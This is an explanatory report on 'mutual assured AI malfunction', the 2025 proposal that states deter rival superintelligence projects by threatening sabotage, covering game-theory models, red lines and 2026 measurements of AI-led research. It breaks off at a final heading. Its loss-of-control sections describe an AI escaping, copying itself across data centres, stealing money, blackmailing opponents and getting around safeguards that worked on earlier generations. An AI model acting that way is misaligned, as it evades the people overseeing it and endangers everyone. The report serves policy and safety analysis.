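# Mutual assured AI malfunction: deterrence by sabotage and the danger of uncontrolled AI

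## The 2025 proposal and the ideas it rests on

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed standoff between rival states, in which each expects the others to sabotage any AI project that threatens them and so holds back from starting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang coined the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and modelled the idea on the Cold War nuclear standoff. They worry that a state might try to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in the hope of dominating everyone else. They call the sabotage a maiming attack, which could be a hacker quietly corrupting a model while it trains or a missile hitting a data centre.

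When the paper appeared in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and he still does. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, now runs a rocket company that NASA has picked for a Mars mission, as Kovac reported in *Ex-Google CEO’s Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission* (2026). Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, until he went to Meta in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. He is now Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that "it is hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over AI that improves itself without constraint, according to Lichtenberg in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026). He added that this path was not inevitable.

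Wang was describing loss of control, when humans can no longer direct, correct or stop a powerful AI system. This can happen without a breakdown, because a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and plans better than they do, could work around their attempts to correct it. The 2025 paper lists this as one of three dangers, along with states using AI against one another and terrorists using it to make weapons. The abstract, however, explains MAIM entirely in terms of dominance, a lead in AI so large that even nuclear-armed rivals are at the leader's mercy. Loss of control appears only in the body of the paper, so readers have to work out how much of the proposal depends on it.

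### Three lines of effort

MAIM is the part of a three-part strategy that deals with deterring other states. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, summarised the strategy in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. To keep deterrence stable, the strategy calls for governments to agree on how a confrontation would escalate, let rivals see some of their AI infrastructure, and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one need not grow into a war.

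To counter terrorists and other non-state groups, the proposal calls for nonproliferation, which borrows from existing controls on weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling. They would also make sure developers guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI, as closely as classified intelligence, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers would add technical safeguards against misuse, much as DNA-synthesis companies screen orders that could help someone make a bioweapon.

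Competitiveness covers what a state does to grow stronger through AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for armed forces to adopt AI in weapons, intelligence and command. It also calls for making chips at home, since an invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply, and for clear legal rules for AI agents and policies to soften the economic shock of automation.

This last part is in some tension with deterrence. A state is supposed to use AI to become richer and better armed without its rivals taking the effort for a bid for dominance. That works only if both sides can tell ordinary progress from the dangerous kind. The proposal's main candidate for the latter is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research.

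### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and his co-authors reached this position partly by ruling out three others. One is to impose no restraints, with no required tests for dangerous capabilities, no export controls on chips, and free release of model weights. Its supporters fear that rules would slow American companies and let China win, and they expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and his colleagues answer that the policy would give terrorists and hostile states access to weapons-grade capabilities, and they do not consider it a serious national security strategy.

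*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers would stop AI development either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous capability such as skilled hacking. It argues that armed forces want those capabilities. Without a way to check compliance, it adds, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would therefore continue too.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that proposed MAIM, objects to a moratorium that nobody enforces. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *TIME* for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. David Abecassis compares that proposal with MAIM in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) and finds that both assume outsiders can spot dangerous progress and stop it by force in time.

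Hendrycks has since moved closer to supporting a moratorium. On 18 November 2026, hours after he had stopped advising several AI companies, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, as Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who was also on the panel, objected that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state. Hendrycks was talking about regulation, which companies must obey, so he did not contradict the 2025 argument outright. But a pause in one country still leaves open what its rivals would do, which was the authors' worry in 2025.

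The last of the rejected strategies is a government project that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, had recommended a similar project. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China could watch such a facility by satellite and would try to wreck the project before the United States either gained the power to dictate terms or lost control of what it was building. MAIM is an attempt to turn this expected reaction into a deterrent.

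### The nuclear model

Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. Striking first is therefore suicidal, and neither side does it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list the conditions this depends on in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, because the victim can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them. Enough of the victim's weapons survive the first strike to retaliate, and the attacker cannot intercept them. The weapons are inert and very hard to set off by accident, so a state can keep them for decades without using them. Both governments also know all of this about each other.

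Mutual assured destruction depends on each side being vulnerable to the other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, because a country with a working shield might strike first without fearing retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on this precedent when they ask states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage.

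In other respects the parallel is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to act before a rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety who worked on the paper, drew this distinction themselves in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Wildeford and Delaney note that the remark about inert weapons also does not apply to AI, since an advanced AI might act without anyone launching it.

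### What deterrence requires

To deter someone from an act is to make the outcome they expect bad enough that they decide against it. There are two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that it can fight off an invader. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties, such as economic sanctions, so that even a successful invader ends up worse off.

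Mutual assured destruction is punishment, because a retaliatory strike cannot save the cities the attacker has already hit. MAIM starts as denial, because the saboteur wants the AI project itself to fail. It becomes punishment further up the escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts from mild to severe, where the threats extend to targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis, who draws on the political scientist Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, observes that denial tends to be more stable and less prone to escalation than punishment. Denial can also be too weak to deter an act unless that act is almost certain to fail.

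From this literature he takes seven conditions for deterrence to succeed:

1. Nobody can commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line, the step that triggers the response.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line and detect a breach.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The other side believes that it has the means to carry out its threat.
5. The other side also believes that it has the will to do so, despite what the response would cost the deterring state itself.
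6. The threatened cost outweighs whatever the other side could gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits at all. It need not be perfectly rational.

Abecassis illustrates the framework with American efforts to keep China from invading Taiwan. The red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic damage. Some of the conditions are easy to meet here, because China cannot invade without attacking and could hardly conceal the attack. Communication is less clear, because the United States deliberately leaves open how it would respond, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

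In the Taiwan case, one state tries to deter the other. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each try to deter the other, so all seven conditions have to hold in both directions. The following sections test the proposal against them.

### Prediction and recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims about MAIM. The descriptive claim is that MAIM already exists between the AI powers, because they can sabotage one another's projects and have reason to. The normative claim is that they should preserve it and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney could not tell which claim the paper was meant to defend, and directed most of their criticism at the descriptive one. Delaney later reviewed the debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* and concluded that the paper had defended both claims and that some of the replies had confused them.

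Khoja conceded the point in a response to Wildeford and Delaney: "This could have been clearer in the paper." He then separated the description from the recommendation. He described states as having the military means to watch and cripple any rival project that needs a vast concentration of compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI. They have a motive to do so when the rival is pulling far ahead, or when they see a high risk that it will lose control of its AI. He recommended that states keep their projects vulnerable even as the technology changes, for instance if developers come to need less centralised compute or begin to fortify their data centres. States could agree to keep compute in a few places, disclose how much they have and what they are using it for, and refrain from some kinds of fortification. One state could force some of these measures on another, for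 example by threatening to sabotage a large underground data centre, but the rest would need consent.

Khoja's descriptive claim covers only what states are able to do and what would tempt them to do it. Delaney uses "descriptive MAIM" for a bolder forecast, that the United States will not build superintelligence alone because Chinese threats or attacks will prevent it. He splits this forecast into three steps and gives each a rough probability. He sees about a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees about a 60% chance of Chinese attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. If those attacks come, he sees another 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%, so the forecast is unlikely to come true on his estimates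 even though he rates each step more likely than not. The total deserves little weight, because the estimates are one analyst's judgements and he treats the steps as largely independent.

In April 2025, Abecassis asked why, export controls aside, nobody could yet see states threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. On Khoja's version, the reason is that no project had yet come close enough to superintelligence to alarm a rival that much. This is plausible, but it also means that the descriptive claim rested only on an argument about incentives, with no actual case to support it.

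The recommendation also does not follow from the description. A government could expect its rivals to try to sabotage it and respond by fortifying its data centres and threatening massive retaliation, which is the opposite of what Khoja recommends. To prefer MAIM, the government must also believe that a shared, slower path to superintelligence is safer than trying to win.

In an appendix of questions and answers, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks on AI projects. This is consistent with the rest of the paper, which predicts sabotage without urging it, and a threat that works need not be carried out. But a threat works only if rivals believe that the state making it is able and willing to act on it. Recommending that states preserve MAIM therefore means recommending that they stay ready to attack and that their rivals know it.

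## Why a rival's project is a threat whether or not it stays under control

A state will attack another country's data centres only if it expects something worse from leaving them alone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any project racing towards superintelligence gives outsiders such a reason, because both ways it can turn out are dangerous to them. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A state that builds superintelligence will either lose control of it or keep control of it.
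2. If it loses control, the AI endangers every country, including those that had no part in building it.
3. If it keeps control, it can develop weapons that leave other states at its mercy.
4. Other states cannot rely on its promise to use that power peacefully.
5. So other states have reason to stop the project without waiting to see which way it goes.

An analyst in Beijing who thinks American engineers are careless can therefore recommend the same thing as one who thinks they are brilliant. Someone who dismisses one danger may still accept the other. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) says he worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to oppress and kill others. He could reject step 2 and still find steps 3 and 4 alarming.

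Step 2 holds for only some kinds of loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a slow kind, in which companies and armies hand one decision after another to AI because those who refuse fall behind, until switching the systems off would wreck the economy. That could happen in any country that adopts AI, and sabotaging a foreign project would not prevent it at home. They also describe an AI that escapes or that someone releases on purpose. It might copy itself across scattered data centres, steal money as North Korean hackers do, blackmail its opponents and eventually spread bioweapons using hacked robots. The robots are speculative, but step 2 doesn't depend on them. An accident in one state threatens the others if the software can copy itself abroad and do serious harm there. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be alarmed by a state that takes this risk.

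For step 3, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, a state could subdue its adversaries with a weapon such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their infrastructure, although their nuclear missiles would still deter an all-out attack. At the higher level, nuclear deterrence fails too. AI might locate submarines that now hide in the ocean, track mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise speed more than any particular weapon, because a state with superhuman scientists and engineers could keep fielding new weapons faster than others could counter them.

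Step 4 is about trust. Russia, they say, would not be reassured by an American promise that a superintelligence was for peaceful purposes. Americans show the same distrust of China. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that Beijing favours arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules (NIPP 2026). It supports this claim about China's motives with comparisons to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union in the Cold War. The claim may be wrong, but a government that believes such things will not rely on a rival's promise for its survival. Even a government that makes such a promise sincerely cannot bind its successors.

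Fear of a rising rival can lead people to discuss a preventive attack without launching one. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries went on to build large nuclear arsenals.

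Researchers also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the description fits the bid for dominance better, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. Their answer depends on steps 2 and 3. If the project would neither escape control nor bring dominance, sabotaging it would just be an attack on another country's industry.

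### Whether superintelligence brings dominance

Wildeford and Delaney agree that losing control could be a catastrophe for everyone. They doubt that keeping control would bring dominance, because that depends on a large gap between the leader and everyone else, and AI might improve without any sudden jump. Writing in 2025, they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, and that gap had not given the United States dominance over China.

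*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the same doubt more precise. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans across all cognitive work.) If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A big lead may also be hard to build, since extra compute and data bring diminishing returns and a follower can train its own models on the leader's outputs. And a state with a better drone design must still manufacture the drones in large numbers before the design can help it win a war.

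Khoja, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, agrees that the gap is what matters but argues that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability once AI development accelerates. If automated research ran ten times as fast as today's, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this could happen, particularly if each generation of AI finds more efficient ways to train the next. Whether those gains would continue or taper off is unknown, and much of the disagreement about dominance is over this question.

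A state that has fallen behind might also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, while keeping out a determined, well-funded state takes level 5. Khoja says such a theft is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. That is fair when the threat is dominance, but theft does nothing to prevent a loss of control, and it gives a dangerous model to a second government that may be in a hurry. The thief would also need the compute and skill to run and improve the model.

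Nuclear weapons are the remaining obstacle to dominance. Wildeford and Delaney think that a state without superintelligence could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Nobody can test this, because the weapons those forces would have to survive do not exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression that an adversary can find and destroy a country's missiles could undermine deterrence. A government might therefore act on a mistaken fear of dominance.

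They also argue that the fast, automated progress most likely to create a decisive lead is the kind most likely to end with no human in charge, and that a government that has lost control of its AI can't dominate anyone. This weakens the case for racing, but it offers the rival little reassurance, because the rival would escape domination only through a loss of control that also endangers it.

### When sabotage pays

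The doubts about dominance make it less likely without ruling it out, so a government has to weigh two uncertain dangers against the cost of an attack. The following illustration is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Sabotage pays when

q × (p × L + (1 − p) × w × D) > C

Here q is the chance that sabotage averts the bad outcome, p is the chance that the rival loses control, and w is the chance that a superintelligence under the rival's control lets the rival dominate. L is the would-be saboteur's loss if the rival loses control, and D is its loss if the rival dominates. C is the loss from carrying out the sabotage, including the risk of a wider war. The factor (1 − p) appears because the rival can dominate only if it keeps control.

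Suppose that q is 0.4, L is 200, D is 100, w is 0.5 and C is 30.

| What the state fears | Calculation | Expected benefit of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance alone | 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 | 20 |
| A 20% chance of lost control alone | 0.4 × 0.2 × 200 | 16 |
| Both | 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 100) | 32 |

Only the two fears together justify an attack that brings a loss of 30. In this example, a government would hold back if it worried about dominance but trusted its rival's engineers, or if it expected an accident but did not fear being conquered.

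Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger claim, that states may threaten sabotage "in either event", which suggests that each danger is enough by itself. With these numbers, that is true only if a state would lose less than 16 by carrying out the sabotage. The loss from a covert operation that spoils a training run might be that small, but the loss from a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory almost certainly would not be. A state is therefore more likely to need both reasons when the sabotage is more violent.

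The racing state could try to persuade its rival not to attack. Sabotage would no longer be worthwhile if the racing state proved that its safety methods worked and so brought p below one in six, or if it convinced the rival that it was unlikely to gain or use the power to dominate and so brought w below about 0.44. Either would be enough here because the rival's expected loss from the project only slightly exceeds the cost of sabotage. If that cost were only 10, the racing state would have to reassure its rival about both safety and dominance, since perfect safety alone would still leave an expected loss of 20 from dominance.

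The formula uses one chance of success for both dangers, although an attack might delay a project long enough to protect the balance of power and only postpone an accident by two years. It also leaves out anything the saboteur gains for its own AI programme. No government knows the quantities in the formula to within five percentage points, yet if the chance of success drops from 40% to 35%, the benefit falls from 32 to 28 and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

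### What the racing state has at stake

Dominance would benefit the state running the project and threaten its rivals, but losing control of the AI would be a disaster for all of them. A second illustration, also this report's own, shows why this difference matters.

Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that wins the race scores +10 and the loser scores −10, but if AI escapes control, both score −100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of losing control, p, is the same whether one state races or both do.

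| What a state does | Expected score | If p is 5% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races while its rival holds back | 10 − 110p | 4.5 | −12 |
| Races, and so does its rival | −100p | −5 | −20 |
| Holds back while its rival races | −10 − 90p | −14.5 | −28 |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice as long as p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the rival races, racing is better whenever p is below 1, because the danger exists either way and a state that holds back only gives up its chance of winning.

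Below 1/11, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to race whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Above 1/11, each does best to match the other, holding back if its rival holds back and racing if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think that the competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race. They count avoiding the mistakes that come from overestimating the other side as part of what the two countries would gain by cooperating.

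*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), finds the same two situations in a more general model. Each country chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c to account for the risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first. Accelerating is best whatever the rival does when (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. Otherwise, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. With the scores used above and almost no chance of the cautious country coming first, the boundary is a 10% risk of losing 100, close to 1/11.

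Threats and reassurance have different roles on each side of that boundary. Below it, a state wants to race even if it is sure that its rival will not, so a threat has to make racing less attractive. Sabotage that simply cancels the project 40% of the time is too weak, because with p at 5%, racing alone would still be worth 2.7, down from 4.5. The attack would also have to make the racing state lose something, such as the money it had already spent on the project, or lead to penalties beyond the project.

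Above the boundary, a state races only because it doesn't trust its rival to hold back. How much trust it needs depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. If it sees a 20% chance of lost control, holding back is the better bet once it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to hold back too. If it sees a 10% chance of lost control, it has to be at least 90% sure. The more both states fear an accident, the less trust they need, though they always need some. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also under constraint. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence.

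In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by the law and policy site Just Security on 17 November 2026, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the game above, that is right if p exceeds 1/11 and each government expects the other to show restraint too. Without that expectation, a rational government races, however frightened it is. The expectation was missing as of September 2026. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down, although they had plenty to talk about. Salib (2026) combines the two approaches in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a mutual one and be ready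 to back the offer with a threat.

### How far the game can be trusted

The most important assumption is that a second racing state adds nothing to the danger. This makes sense if the race ends as soon as one state reaches superintelligence, because only the winner's AI can then escape. But if both projects run to completion and each carries its own separate risk, holding back becomes the best choice once that risk exceeds 10%, even against a rival that races, because joining in nearly doubles the chance of catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues also assume that one accelerating country creates the whole risk, and they list this among the assumptions that later work should vary.

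In the game, both states also have the same estimate of p. Suppose one government puts it at 5% and the other at 20%. The optimistic government races whatever its rival does. The pessimistic one knows this and races too, even though it would have held back if its rival shared its fears. Evidence about the danger therefore helps only if it convinces the less worried government.

The assumptions of equal stakes and even odds also matter. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, treats the AI race as closer to a stag hunt. Its author grants in a comment that both sides may prefer a race to a mutual pause if winning is worth more than losing costs and the danger is very small. The same happens here if winning is worth 20 instead of 10 and the danger is below about 5%. Both states then expect to gain from racing each other, and neither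 wants an agreement.

A state that is well ahead has a similar reason to refuse a truce. With the original scores and an 80% chance of winning, it prefers racing to mutual restraint whenever p is below about 6%. At even odds, it never prefers racing. This fits an argument published by Lawfare, a legal and national security site, that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest over powerful military technology is. A truce preserves a balance of power that a close race would put at risk. A government confident of its lead is therefore the hardest to persuade.

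Countries can also change course along the way, so Abraham and colleagues add repeated rounds. In each round, AGI may or may not arrive, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If careful development earns more in the early rounds, it can keep both countries cautious even when the final prize outweighs the danger. That restraint weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds of ordinary earnings remain. When the danger outweighs the prize, the approach of AGI instead strengthens the case for caution.

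Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to resolve the dilemma by revising its payoffs. They begin with 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. They then cut mutual racing to 1 because of the risks of a race, and racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the revised table, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their better argument is that a state can influence its rival's choice. Racing gives the rival a reason to race too, while a state that holds back can use deterrence and cooperation to keep its rival from starting.

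### How much risk a government will accept

Hendrycks and colleagues write that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. If several powers accept such a risk, each one exposes the whole world to it.

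The two-state game suggests that states could gamble this way even if they don't believe it is "better to be dead than Red". In the game, losing to a rival is only a tenth as bad as losing control, so neither state would choose losing control over losing to its rival. Yet each accepts any risk short of certainty once it is convinced that the other will race. A calm government may therefore gamble as recklessly as a fanatical one if it believes it cannot affect the danger.

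Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, how large a risk they should accept, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep their tolerance for losing control of AI close to Compton's limit.

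Each limit implies a judgement about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with victory. A state that would accept a 10% risk of losing control in order to win, with no rival racing against it, treats the catastrophe as at most nine times as bad as victory is good. Under Compton's limit the ratio is about 333,000. A state could easily reach a ratio that high if it counts the survival of humanity, including people not yet born, but probably not if it counts only its own position over the next few decades.

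Current estimates of the danger are far above Compton's limit. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen. That is over 30,000 times the limit. It is one researcher's personal estimate, and it covers extinction from AI of any origin, so it cannot be used as the value of p for a single project.

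Compton's scientists could also calculate the risk from known physics. Nobody can yet do that for a superintelligence, so a government can't show that its project meets the limit. A project that could be shown to meet it would be harder to deter. Its own side would have little reason to fear an accident, and its rivals would fear only its dominance. In the sabotage example, that fear counts for 20 in favor of an attack, and 30 counts against it.

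## Fully automated AI research as the trigger for sabotage

A government prepared to sabotage a rival's project has to decide what would make it act. Hendrycks and colleagues think AGI is too vague a trigger because AI gets good at some tasks long before others. It might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes, so no single moment would mark the arrival of AGI. They prefer to watch for particular capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Their main candidate for a red line is autonomous research, which they call an intelligence recursion and expect to lead to superintelligence.

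### How a recursion would work

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon surpass people. I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine rapidly and repeatedly improves its own design. Hendrycks and colleagues replace Good's single machine with many AIs. In their example, a developer builds one AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace, then copies it 10,000 times. The copies design the next generation of AI, which takes over the research and designs its own successor.

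Multiplying the two numbers gives the labour of a million human researchers, but progress would not be a million times faster. Research also needs chips and time for experiments, and thousands of copies of one system would often duplicate each other's work. The paper also considers a more modest tenfold overall speedup, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

An intelligence explosion would follow only if new generations of AI came quickly and the gains did not soon level off. Even without an explosion, an intelligence recursion could put a state well ahead of its rivals. The definition of recursion excludes AI-assisted research, in which people direct the work and use AI to speed it up. Every leading developer already works that way, so the red line depends on the difference between assisted and fully automated research.

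### Why control would fail by default

Hendrycks and his co-authors think developers can control individual AI systems reasonably well, but they write that if people start a recursion at full speed, "losing control is highly likely and the default".

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers must control the first generation of AIs to control any later one. Developers can adjust a model's values, limit its hacking ability, cut its data centre off from the internet, and use lie detectors and other AIs to look for deception, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider these methods only moderately dependable. Each new generation may also get around safeguards that worked on the previous one, so the safeguards have to improve as fast as the AIs do. Only the AIs can work that fast, so people have to rely on the systems they are trying to check.

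Engineers usually deal with unreliable safeguards by testing them and fixing what breaks. In fully automated AI research, a large-scale test of a later generation of AI would itself risk disaster, and a developer that lost control could not go back to a safer version. Thorough human review would help, but it would slow the research to human speed, and a state racing its rivals would be tempted to skip it.

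Small risks also add up over many generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of staying under control, the chance that ten in a row all do is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. This assumes that the risk stays constant, but AI researchers might improve the safeguards as they go. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a racing state is unlikely to let them, because work on safeguards uses compute that could otherwise speed up development. This is a plausible account of why a recursion would be hard to control, but nobody has run one, and the paper does not put a number on "highly likely".

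### One line for two fears

Hendrycks and Khoja also call a recursion the most plausible path to dominance, since it could widen a small lead. A state could therefore adopt this red line because it fears a rival's dominance or because it fears a loss of control. If China threatened to sabotage any American recursion, other states could not tell from the threat alone whether Chinese leaders expected the Americans to succeed or to lose control. Hendrycks and Khoja's choice of red line doesn't show which danger worries them more either, and a summary near the end of their paper lists deterrence as the response to both destabilising superweapons and losing control of a recursion.

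The two fears come apart in less extreme cases:

| Project | Threat of dominance | Threat of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| The leading state runs a fully autonomous recursion | High | High |
| The leading state speeds up research greatly, but people check every important step | High | Lower |
| A state far behind runs a fully autonomous recursion | Low unless it overtakes the leader | High |

A government that feared only a rival's dominance would watch how fast the rival was pulling ahead. It might attack a leading project that was well supervised and ignore a poorly supervised one that was far behind. If it feared only an accident, it would care most about whether people were still checking the work, so it might make the opposite choice.

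Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the major powers will eventually run a slow recursion together, with little tolerance for risk and an agreed way to share the benefits. The slow pace would reduce the danger of losing control, and joint supervision would keep any one country from dominating the others. Their red line therefore rules out only a fast recursion that a single state runs on its own.

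### Danger without full autonomy

A red line works only if a state cannot do the dangerous thing without crossing it. Full automation is therefore a poor red line, because AI research can speed up enormously while people still do part of it.

Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research programme almost instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at their old pace. The programme then runs ten times as fast, which is the speedup in the paper's example, even though it still relies on human researchers. Real programmes also have to wait for experiments to run, so they would need more automation to reach the same speed. But a state could still gain a dominant lead without fully automating its AI research.

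The people who remain offer more protection against losing control, provided they understand what they are approving. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how oversight can fail in military AI. An officer who is supposed to authorise each decision may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept" because events move too fast to do anything else. The same could happen to a research manager.

David Abecassis of MIRI objects that the line also comes very late. He argues that by the time a state deploys AIs that can carry out a recursion, there is almost no margin for error. The same systems might be writing ordinary software one month and designing a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal soon after. He thinks the gap between acceptable use and a decisive advantage, which he calls "breakout", a term from nuclear weapons policy, is too short for a rival to respond.

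If the line is drawn earlier, at the ability to automate research, a developer could cross it by accident. A developer trying to build a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher, because AI research consists largely of programming. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, with further training or with software that lets it work as an agent, so a model that tests below the line in March might test above it in June.

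Abecassis points out that a red line broad enough to cover the relevant abilities would also cover much of the AI that Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to keep developing to strengthen their economies. He would rather stop the process earlier, at the chips or large data centres that advanced AI requires.

### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

When the paper appeared in March 2025, fully autonomous research was a long way off. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, shows how much had changed at one leading developer by then. It includes an index of how much of the company's research and development its AI model, Claude, performs.

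The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, to AL5, where it does the task with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that this figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. It also reported that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

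To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task types. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. This may be a sensible way for a company to track its own progress, but a rival government would hardly accept the AI's own assessment of how independently it works.

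METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

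Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

### A forecast for 2027

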